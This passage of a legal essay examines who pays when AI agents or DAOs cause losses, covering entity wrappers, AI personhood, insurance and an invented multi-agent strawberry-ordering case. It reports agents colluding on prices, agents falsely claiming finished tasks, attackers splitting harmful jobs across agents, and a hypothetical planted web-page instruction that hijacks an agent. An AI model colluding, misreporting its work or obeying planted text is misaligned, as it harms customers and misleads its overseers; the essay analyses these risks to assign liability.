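Cayman foundations are more popular. Cayman Finance's *Cayman Islands emerges as global hub for Web3 foundations* (2025) counted more than 1,300 foundation companies at the end of 2024, up from 790 a year earlier. Some of these foundations manage family wealth and have nothing to do with DAOs. At least 17 foundations had treasuries over $100 million. Cayman Finance, an industry body, attributes much of the demand to the Lido ruling, but Judge Chhabria issued it in November 2024, after most of that year's growth. New registrations fell from 590 in 2024 to 475 in 2025, according to Cayman Finance's *Cayman company and partnership registrations reach record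 levels* (2026).

A DAO can put only some of its property in a wrapper. *Aave proposes Cayman foundation for DAO intellectual property* (Jones, 2026) describes the lending DAO Aave's plan to have a memberless foundation hold its trademarks, domains and code. That would protect the brand, but a foundation that only owns trademarks would not obviously be liable for the lending.

Britain has not followed Wyoming. In *Decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs)* (July 2024), the Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales, saw no current need for a special DAO entity. It observed that many DAOs already use ordinary companies, and that inventing a new kind of organization does not exempt anyone from existing law. It thought a nonprofit association with limited liability might merit further work. The government had not asked it for formal recommendations.

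### The protection is still untested

No court appears to have decided whether any of these wrappers protects a DAO's token holders. *Cayman Islands Foundation Companies* (2024), by Walkers, a law firm that promotes the structure, calls the liability shield "as yet untested" in the Cayman courts. Wyoming's forms also seem untested in court.

The Lido case comes closest to a test. Judge Chhabria found a partnership plausible there even though the founders had website companies. The SEC likewise charged Mango DAO despite the two registered entities beside it. A wrapper is therefore most likely to work if it actually runs the business, holds the money and signs the contracts.

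But the entity also needs some independence from token holders. *DAO Strategy and Legal Wrappers* (2022), published by Paradigm, one of the investors in the Lido case, warned that a court might disregard the entity if token holders direct the people running it. Walkers presents it as an advantage that directors take instructions from the DAO. Shareholders also instruct companies by voting, so following votes shouldn't by itself lead a court to disregard the entity. The risk is greater if a few large holders move money as they like without a vote.

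A plaintiff in another state could also ask that state's courts to ignore Wyoming's rules. American courts usually apply the law of the place where an entity was formed to decide whether its owners owe its debts, but they have little experience with unregistered entities. Adopting a wrapper also doesn't normally cancel debts members already owed.

### When the wrapper is nearly empty

Limited liability is fairly easy to justify when creditors chose to deal with the company. A bank can refuse to lend to a company that has only $500, or ask its owner for a guarantee. The shopkeeper beside the flooded office had no such choice. If the building's owner had put the heating agent in a separate company with $500, and a court respected the separation, the shopkeeper would bear $29,500 of her $30,000 loss.

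Lawmakers could require a minimum amount of capital. This is easy to check when a company forms but becomes less useful as the company spends the money. A fixed sum would also be too high for an agent that books haircuts and too low for one that runs boilers. The Cayman statute instead bars a foundation from giving away assets if that would leave it unable to pay its debts as they fall due. This helps people the foundation already owes, but not someone the agent injures later.

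Courts can also pierce the entity, making its owner liable, by treating it as the owner's alter ego. Too little capital counts in favor of piercing, but judges often want something more, such as the owner mixing personal funds with the entity's. In *Walkovszky v. Carlton* (1966), a taxi hit a pedestrian. The fleet's owner had divided it among ten companies, each with one or two cabs and the minimum insurance of $10,000 per cab. New York's highest court refused to make him pay merely because each company had so little, and said the legislature should raise the required insurance if it was too low. A deployer who puts each of ten agents in its own thinly funded company could rely on that case.

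Henry Hansmann and Reinier Kraakman proposed a more radical answer in *Toward Unlimited Shareholder Liability for Corporate Torts* (1991). Shareholders would owe a company's unpaid accident debts in proportion to their shares. In the earlier Lido example, the holder of 132 tokens would owe about $4 of a $30 million shortfall, and a creditor could not demand the rest from him. This is much fairer to small holders than partnership liability, but collecting $4 from each of thousands of strangers would cost more than it raised.

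Insurance is the most practical solution, because a company with almost no money of its own can still have a policy that pays $1 million. It works only if the policy covers what the agent did.

### Companies with no human members

So far, each wrapper has had people behind it. In *The Implications of Modern Business-Entity Law for the Regulation of Autonomous Systems* (2015), the law professor Shawn Bayern argued that American company law might already let software run a company with no members.

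In Bayern's method, a founder forms a limited liability company and adopts an operating agreement that requires the company to do whatever a particular program decides. She transfers money and the program to the company, then resigns, leaving it without members. Under many state laws, a company without members would normally dissolve after 90 days, but Bayern reads the uniform act they are based on as letting the operating agreement override that rule. If a court disagreed, two companies could own each other, so that each always had a member.

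The legal person would be the company, not the program. The company could own a wallet, rent a server and be sued, while the program determined what the company did.

Matthew Scherer rejected this reading in *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues* (2018). He argued that legislators allowed a company to survive briefly without members so that somebody could take over, and that courts are unlikely to let one last forever on that basis. In *Algorithmic Entities* (2018), Lynn LoPucki accepted that such companies were possible but considered them dangerous. A criminal could set one up and walk away, leaving nobody to jail. A state that banned them might achieve little, because founders could register in another state that wanted the fees.

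Scherer probably has the better prediction of what a judge would do, at least once the company had harmed someone. Judges can dissolve companies, and they dislike results that leave nobody responsible. But a judge can act only after somebody sues, and by then the program may have been trading for years.

Wyoming's laws come close to Bayern's idea but don't adopt it. The 2021 law lets smart contracts manage a company, but the company must have at least one member, and the law's original version also required that somebody be able to update the contracts. A Cayman foundation can have no members but still needs a supervisor and a secretary. Nouns DAO asked Wyoming to let AI agents help administer nonprofit associations as long as human members could override them. The 2026 act contains no such clause, and an administrator must still be a "person," which can be a company but not a program. A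 human administrator can still use an AI agent as a tool.

### Making the AI system itself a legal person

In February 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider giving the most sophisticated robots a special legal status as "electronic persons" that would have to make good the damage they caused. Such a robot would need its own assets, perhaps from a fund that its makers and users paid into. A victim could then claim from the fund without working out which of several companies had made the mistake.

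*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025), by Joel Leibo and colleagues, treats legal personality as a bundle of rights and duties that a society can assign separately, for instance to give courts something to sanction when no human owner is available. Maritime law similarly lets a claimant sue a ship, have it seized in port and get paid from its sale, even if the owner is unknown. This approach would suit the agent that kept paying for its own server years after its deployer had died.

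Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024) that future AI systems with their own goals should be able to own property and make contracts. They are more concerned with peace between humans and AI than with compensation. A system with something to lose would have a reason to keep its agreements. The argument depends on the system caring about its property, and an agent that buys printer paper presumably doesn't.

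Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant argue against legal personality for AI systems in *Of, for, and by the People* (2017). They warn that people would use artificial persons to avoid their own liability, and that nobody could effectively hold these artificial persons to account. In 2018 more than 150 experts signed an open letter opposing the European Parliament's idea. The Parliament dropped it in October 2020, concluding that the law did not need to give AI systems legal personality.

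For now, the opponents of legal personality seem right about compensation. Compulsory insurance for the people who deploy agents could provide everything useful in the 2017 proposal, including the fund. Legal personality would add a defendant that has only the money somebody chose to give it. An agent with no owner is the best case for an exception, but a court could appoint a receiver for its wallet without treating the agent as a legal person.

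Several American states have already ruled out legal personality for AI systems: Idaho in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024. Utah's law bars government bodies, including courts, from recognizing an AI system as a legal person. That might not stop Bayern's scheme, because the legal person there is a company. Ohio's House Bill 469, introduced in September 2025, would also bar AI systems from owning property or serving as a company's director or manager.

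### What insurers cover in 2026

A business's existing insurance may no longer cover the AI agents it deploys. For a long time policies often covered them by default because they did not mention AI, but that has started to change. Verisk, which writes standard forms for American insurers, released optional exclusions for generative AI that insurers could add to general liability policies from January 2026. The broadest removes cover for bodily injury and property damage as well as for claims such as defamation. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted an even wider exclusion, which would apply to almost any use of AI, for policies covering directors and professional mistakes.

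These exclusions leave room for dispute. If the heating agent used a language model to read weather forecasts and then closed a valve, the insurer would argue that the flood arose from generative AI. The building's owner would answer that a closed valve isn't generated content. She would prefer to have settled the question before buying the policy.

Other insurers sell cover specifically for AI. In 2025 the Canadian company Armilla began offering a policy through Lloyd's of London that can pay when an AI system performs worse than expected. If tests had shown a chatbot to be 95 percent accurate and it later fell to 85 percent, the policy could pay for the resulting claims. It would help a deployer less if the agent had performed badly from the start. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a startup that launched the same year, tests agents against its own safety standard and arranges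 insurance for those that pass. In early 2026 the voice company ElevenLabs announced a policy of this kind for its agents.

DAOs have made similar arrangements on a smaller scale. In *The Legal Landscape for DAOs*, Matsumura and Hopkins recommend insurance alongside legal wrappers and describe a product from their own law firm, Fenwick, that extends directors' insurance to investors and people who take part in governance. Wyoming also lets its nonprofit associations buy insurance for members and administrators. These policies mainly protect the people who might be sued, and help victims only because an insured defendant can pay.

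Insurers struggle to price coverage for AI agents because they have few past claims to work from and because many losses could happen at once. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 deployers, each with a one-in-1,000 chance of a $100,000 loss in a year. It should expect about ten claims, totaling $1 million. But if all 10,000 use the same model, and a faulty update causes the loss at every one of them, the claims total $1 billion. Car insurers don't face this problem because one driver's mistake doesn't cause all the other drivers they cover to crash.

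Some proposals would make insurance compulsory. In the same October 2020 vote, the European Parliament called for operators of high-risk AI systems to carry insurance, with liability of up to €2 million for deaths and injuries and €1 million for property damage. Even the Commission's AI Liability Directive, which it later abandoned, did not require insurance. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Gabriel Weil proposes insurance requirements for developers of dangerous systems, so that they cannot take risks larger than they could pay for.

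Compulsory insurance answers the objection about legal entities with no assets better than minimum capital does, and a careful insurer would charge more for an agent with no spending limit. But insurers would then decide who may use AI agents. If they refused to cover small businesses, or charged them as much as large ones, the requirement would in effect ban those businesses from using agents. Starting with agents that can injure strangers makes the most sense, since businesses that trade with each other can already ask for proof of insurance.

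### What a deployer should settle before launch

The first step is to have one registered entity answer for the agent, with its name and address on the agent's website, invoices and emails. A customer who can easily find the right company has less reason to sue everyone around it. Ooki DAO had nobody with authority to accept court papers. Lido's companies denied controlling Lido, and the investors became targets of the lawsuit. The entity should also hold the payment account, the hosting contract and the model account, because a company that only lends its name may not convince a court.

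The deployer should then agree with the platform, the model provider and any co-owners on how they will share losses. The people behind bZx left this until after the theft, when token holders voted on compensation and favored victims who held the same token. A fair division is easier to agree on before anyone knows who has lost money. The amounts matter too. If the wholesaler pays its platform $200 a month, and the contract limits the platform's liability to a year's fees, the wholesaler can recover at most $2,400 of the $78,400 that an early alert would have saved. It could negotiate a higher limit for failed alerts or insure the difference. These agreements do not bind the shopkeeper or other outsiders, who can still sue whoever was at fault.

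A deployer needs more than a general assurance that it is insured. bZx advertised an insurance fund but left many of its victims with debt tokens. The deployer should describe a few specific accidents to its insurer, such as a burst pipe, 20 unwanted orders, and a purchase caused by text planted to trick the agent, and ask for written confirmation of which ones the policy covers. The policy should name the entity that runs the agent, and its limit should reflect how much the agent could spend and how much damage it could cause.

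Logs should show what the agent did and who changed its instructions, permissions and spending limits. In the DAO cases, blockchains preserved every vote and payment, but often only under an address that nobody could connect to a person. The deployer should also keep the model version and the agent's inputs, somewhere the agent can't delete them, for as long as someone could still sue, which is often two or three years for a personal injury in the United States. Without these records, a careful deployer may be unable to prove that it was careful. Few people should have access to them, since they may include customers' private messages.

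Finally, somebody has to be able to stop the agent, and they have to have practiced doing so. The DAO's founders had no way to undo the 2016 theft short of changing Ethereum itself. A realistic test would take place at night and begin with an alert to the phone of the person on call. That person should block new payments, revoke the agent's passwords, end the program and check that it doesn't restart. Somebody should time them, because an agent like the wholesaler's can place another $4,900 order every ten minutes.

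## Working through a loss caused by several agents

The AI agents in the earlier examples each worked for one deployer. When different firms' agents respond to one another, they can cause a loss even though each follows its instructions. The injured customer may not be able to tell whose agent went wrong.

Testing each agent separately doesn't rule this out. Anderson argues in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that a group of agents may lack the safety properties of its members. In the espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, for example, the attackers split harmful jobs into harmless-looking pieces and gave each piece to a separate agent.

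### How agents cause harm together

Agents can fail to share what they know. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a test in which groups of four agents chose between two options, such as two job candidates. All four agents had the facts favoring the worse option, while the facts favoring the better one were divided among them. A single agent with all the facts chose correctly nearly every time. Groups running the company's Mythos 5 model chose correctly about 85 percent of the time, compared with only 17 to 36 percent for groups running the other models.

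In a feedback loop, agents react to changes they caused. In the best-known example, on May 6, 2010, the US stock market lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes while automated trading programs responded to one another's trades. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) notes that later research found the programs contributed to the crash but did not cause it. In one of Anthropic's experiments, agents had to get jobs through a system with limited capacity and had no way to coordinate. They wrote programs that asked for a place 30 times a second. In one run, the system accepted 117 of their 2.4 million requests.

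Agents can also settle on high prices without discussing them, which economists call tacit collusion. In an Anthropic experiment, three to eight agents sold goods that cost each of them the same amount, and each tried to maximize its own profit. When they had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without the channel, they still matched each other's prices to the penny by reading a public list of offers.

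Some models collude more readily than others. In Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), AI models run competing vending machines in simulated markets. Claude Opus 5 proposed or joined a price cartel in all six of its games, while its successor, Opus 5.5, considered and rejected collusion about thirty times. According to the economic model in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), colluding agents also find it harder to keep prices high when some are less patient than others, because an impatient agent has more reason to undercut its rivals now.

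### Why the cause is hard to trace

Each firm usually sees only its own agent's part in the loss. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) points out that a small failure can spread through a network of agents that are all working properly, so no single act looks like the legal cause. A product defect claim may fail if every component met its specification. Some losses are also visible only in aggregate. If colluding agents add three cents to each of a million purchases, no buyer loses enough to justify suing.

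Software can help with the tracing, but early results were poor. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) collected failure logs from 127 systems of cooperating agents, with notes identifying the agent and the step responsible for each failure. Their best automated method identified the right agent 53.5 percent of the time and the right step only 14.2 percent of the time. *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026), a survey, cites at least ten later papers on the problem. Even a perfect method would only find the step that made the task fail, and a court would still have to decide whether somebody should have guarded against it.

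The agents' own reports can also be wrong. For *Agents of Chaos* (2026), twenty researchers spent two weeks testing agents that had email accounts and could run commands on a computer. In several cases, an agent reported that it had finished a task when the state of the system showed that it had not. *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) proposes using the log of exchanges as the main evidence in a lawsuit, because it can show where the agents departed from their authorized task. That seems right, as long as someone checks the log against outside records such as bank statements and suppliers' order books.

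American lawmakers have not written special rules for such cases, so for now an injured customer has to use the older ones. *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported in October that the White House preferred lawsuits to new regulations, that experts doubted existing law would cover rogue agents, and that Congress was drafting bills.

### An invented case: three firms and too many strawberries

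This case is fictional. Firms A, B and C run a purchasing service under a shared brand name. A's agent forecasts how much each customer needs, B's agent places orders in the customer's name, and C's agent tracks suppliers' remaining stock. For two years the firms have chosen customers together, split the revenue 60/30/10, and paid for refunds and servers in the same proportions, but they have no written agreement. The service has no assets of its own. A has $400,000, while B and C can pay whatever a court orders.

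A supermarket hires the service to buy its fruit. Early one Saturday, B's agent buys the $50,000 of strawberries that the supermarket needs. The purchase reduces the growers' stocks, so C's agent reports a shortage. A has told its agent to double the next order whenever fruit is running short, so B's agent buys another $100,000 worth. This reduces the stocks further, and orders for $200,000, $400,000, $800,000 and $1.6 million follow. The loop ends that evening only because the growers have nothing left to sell.

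The supermarket now has $3.1 million of strawberries it didn't want. It sells some for $100,000 and the rest rot, so it loses $3.0 million.

### From the brand name to a finding of fault

The brand name on the supermarket's contract does not belong to a registered company, so the supermarket has to find the firms behind it. A sends the invoices, and its payment records lead to B and C. All three have registered addresses where the supermarket can serve court papers. It should sue each firm as well as the partnership, so it can collect from any of them.

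The supermarket will try to prove that the firms are partners. Splitting the revenue would not be enough by itself to make them partners, but these firms also share the costs, which means they share the profits, and they run the business together. C's share is small, but C operates one of the three agents. This is stronger evidence than Judge Chhabria had about some of the investors in Lido, but the supermarket would still have to prove its allegations.

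A controlled the doubling rule, B controlled the spending, and C controlled the stock reports. Any of them could have broken the loop by stopping its own agent. If the firms are partners, the supermarket doesn't need to show whose control mattered most. It should still collect evidence of this in case the partnership claim fails.

The supermarket is liable as principal for the purchases, because the growers had good reason to believe that B's agent could buy for it. The orders were spread across many growers, and none saw enough of them to suspect a mistake, so the supermarket has to pay them all. It can then claim the money from the firms. B can't avoid liability by showing that its agent bought only what A's agent requested, because both agents were doing the partnership's ordinary business.

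The supermarket would have a weak claim against the developer of the underlying model, because the model followed A's instruction and the developer knew nothing about the service. Product liability rarely covers a purely financial loss, and the strawberries rotted only because the supermarket had too many of them. The supermarket's lawyers should still check whether the developer had changed the model shortly before that Saturday.

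The remaining basis for liability is fault. The supermarket was a customer that trusted the firms with its money, so it has a good argument that they owed it a duty of care. B could have set a daily spending limit of $150,000 at almost no cost. The first two orders would have gone through but not the third, leaving $100,000 of unwanted fruit, which the supermarket could probably have sold. A could have limited how many times its agent doubled an order. The firms only had to foresee that a large purchase reduces stocks, not the events of this particular Saturday.

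The firms had also tested their agents only separately. Hammond and colleagues describe this as normal practice, even though AI systems will soon be interacting with one another. Running the three agents together in a simulated market for an afternoon would probably have revealed the loop.

Hawthorne, in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, asks whether negligence is an adequate framework if reasonable care cannot remove the risk of harm. That problem does not arise here, because a spending limit would have prevented nearly all of the loss. It would if the firms had tested the agents together, set sensible limits and lost the money anyway. The supermarket would then have to rely mostly on the promises in its contract.

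### What each firm pays

If each firm owed only its share, A would owe $1.8 million, B $0.9 million and C $0.3 million. A has only $0.4 million, so the supermarket would collect 0.4 + 0.9 + 0.3 = $1.6 million and lose the other $1.4 million.

If the firms are partners, they are jointly and severally liable, so the supermarket recovers all $3.0 million. B and C then have to divide the $1.4 million that A cannot pay. Under the uniform partnership law, solvent partners cover an insolvent partner's shortfall in the proportions in which they share losses, as the official comment in the Maine Legislature's *An Act To Establish the Uniform Partnership Act* explains. B and C share losses 3 to 1 (30 to 10), so B pays $1.05 million on top of its own $0.9 million share, for a total of $1.95 million. C pays $0.35 million on top of its $0.3 million share, for a total of $0.65 million.

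The supermarket doesn't have to follow that division and could collect the whole $3.0 million from C. C would then have to recover $1.95 million from B and $0.4 million from A. If A's other creditors collected its money first, B would bear $2.25 million and C $0.75 million.

B and C would probably argue about the percentages. Under the default rule of equal shares, which also appears in the Maine Legislature's text, each firm would owe $1.0 million. A would be $0.6 million short, and B and C would each bear $1.3 million. B would save $0.65 million by persuading the court that the firms had never agreed on unequal shares. C would answer that two years of splitting revenue and bills 60/30/10 shows an unwritten agreement. C probably has the better argument.

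If a company with $0.5 million in assets and $1.0 million of insurance had instead run the service and signed the contract, the supermarket would recover $1.5 million, half of its loss. It could recover more only if it showed that one of the firms was liable for its own acts. If B's staff had carelessly removed a spending limit, for example, the supermarket could pursue B for the remaining $1.5 million. But if the policy excluded losses caused by generative AI, the company itself could pay only $0.5 million.

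| Arrangement | A bears | B bears | C bears | Supermarket loses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each firm owes only its share | $0.4 million | $0.9 million | $0.3 million | $1.4 million |
| Partners sharing losses 60/30/10 | $0.4 million | $1.95 million | $0.65 million | Nothing |
| Partners sharing losses equally | $0.4 million | $1.3 million | $1.3 million | Nothing |
| Insured company, firms not liable for their own acts | Nothing beyond its investment | Nothing beyond its investment | Nothing beyond its investment | $1.5 million |

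### If C had only invested

Suppose the firms are unincorporated again, but A and B run all three agents. C has put in $200,000 for 10 percent of the revenue and has no say in how the service operates. C is now probably not a partner. Its position resembles Robot Ventures' in the Lido case.

The supermarket still recovers $3.0 million because B is solvent, but B now has to cover A's whole shortfall and bears $2.6 million. The supermarket would be worse off only if B were short of money too. If B had just $0.5 million, the supermarket could collect $0.9 million from A and B together, and losing C as a defendant would cost it $2.1 million.

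If C had chosen which customers to accept and could veto changes to the agents, the supermarket could argue that C was a partner after all.

### If the agents had met in a market

Now suppose the three firms had never dealt with each other. The supermarket hires A alone, and A's agent goes to an online market. There it finds B's agent, which buys fruit for a fee. It also finds stock reports that C's agent publishes for anyone to read. The same loop follows.

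The firms are not partners, because they do not run a business together. The supermarket's contract is with A, which has only $0.4 million. To collect more, the supermarket has to show that B or C owed it a duty and was careless. B's agent bought fruit in the supermarket's name, so B plausibly owed it a duty even though the loss was financial. C published accurate figures to the whole market and probably owes nothing.

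The rules on concurrent wrongdoers, which apply when separate careless acts combine to cause one loss, partly fill the gap. Under the traditional American rule of joint and several liability, each wrongdoer owes the whole amount if there is no reasonable way to divide the harm. *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (2025) describes courts as returning to this rule when they cannot separate the causes. Hammond and colleagues also think it could help, once it is clear who is responsible for each agent.

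But many states have restricted the traditional rule. Some make each wrongdoer pay only for its percentage of the fault. Texas generally makes a defendant liable for the whole loss only if it bears more than half the responsibility.

Suppose a jury assigns 70 percent of the fault to A for the doubling rule and 30 percent to B for the missing limit. Under the traditional rule, B must pay the $2.6 million that A can't, and the supermarket recovers everything. In a state that limits B to its own share, B pays $0.9 million and the supermarket collects only $1.3 million. Texas would reach the same result because B's share is below half. If the jury had reversed the percentages, Texas would make B liable for the full $3.0 million.

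C benefits most from the change because it pays nothing as a stranger, whereas as a partner it bore $0.65 million even though its agent had reported the stocks correctly. Partnership law makes firms share losses because they share a business, but the rules on concurrent wrongdoers apply only to those at fault.

Sometimes a plaintiff can prove that two defendants were careless but not which of them caused the loss. In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters carelessly fired toward a third man, and nobody could tell whose shot had hit his eye. California's highest court required each hunter to prove that he had not caused the injury. The supermarket could make the same argument if A and B had both run badly designed agents and the logs showing whose agent placed the orders were missing. It could not make that argument against a thousand deployers in the market, most of whom had done nothing wrong.

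In such a crowded market, the best defendant may be the company that runs it. *Operational Agency* (2026) discusses platforms on which thousands of agents learn from one another, where harm may be impossible to trace to any one person's choices. It argues that letting agents interact without restrictions is itself a design decision, and that a court can ask whether the operator took reasonable care in making it. A rule that paused any order four times a customer's usual size would have stopped the $200,000 order.

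Noam Kolt's *Governing AI Agents* makes a related proposal, to allocate liability according to who could have prevented the harm and who has the resources to remedy it. The market's operator may meet both conditions. But ability to pay is a weak reason to hold a stranger liable when it took proper care, because a stranger, unlike a partner, has not agreed to share in the business.

These rules also cannot help if nobody broke the law. Suppose the growers' agents had only matched each other's published prices and the supermarket had overpaid by $3.0 million. A price-fixing claim under American antitrust law generally requires an agreement, and copying a public price is not one. The supermarket would have a better case if the logs showed the agents negotiating a minimum price in private, although a court would still have to decide whether that counted as an agreement between the growers.

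### If an outsider had planted the instruction

Suppose the three firms are partners again, but an unknown trader with strawberries to sell has hidden instructions in a web page that C's agent reads. The instructions are to report a shortage after every order, even though the growers have plenty of fruit. The trader is liable for the full $3.0 million because he caused the loss deliberately, but the supermarket may never find him.

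The firms still owe the money if they were careless. They can hardly call the attack unforeseeable, since the agents in *Agents of Chaos* obeyed people other than their owners and spread unsafe practices to one another. The $150,000 limit would have stopped these orders too. C now looks more careless than before because its agent trusted the page, but the supermarket can still collect from any of the partners.

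The amount the firms owe could change. If a jury assigned 80 percent of the fault to the trader and 20 percent to the partnership, the firms would pay only $0.6 million in a state that limits wrongdoers to their own shares, and the supermarket would lose the other $2.4 million. The American Law Institute recommends that defendants who fail to protect someone from a specific risk of deliberate wrongdoing owe the wrongdoer's share as well as their own. Under that rule, the firms would again owe $3.0 million. This is the better rule for planted instructions, because otherwise the firms would owe less the more blame the jury put on the attacker they had failed to stop.

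If the firms had taken sensible precautions against the attack, an ordinary negligence claim would fail. The supermarket would have a better chance if the court compared the agents' conduct with that of a careful human buyer, who would probably have called a grower before ordering $1.6 million of strawberries.
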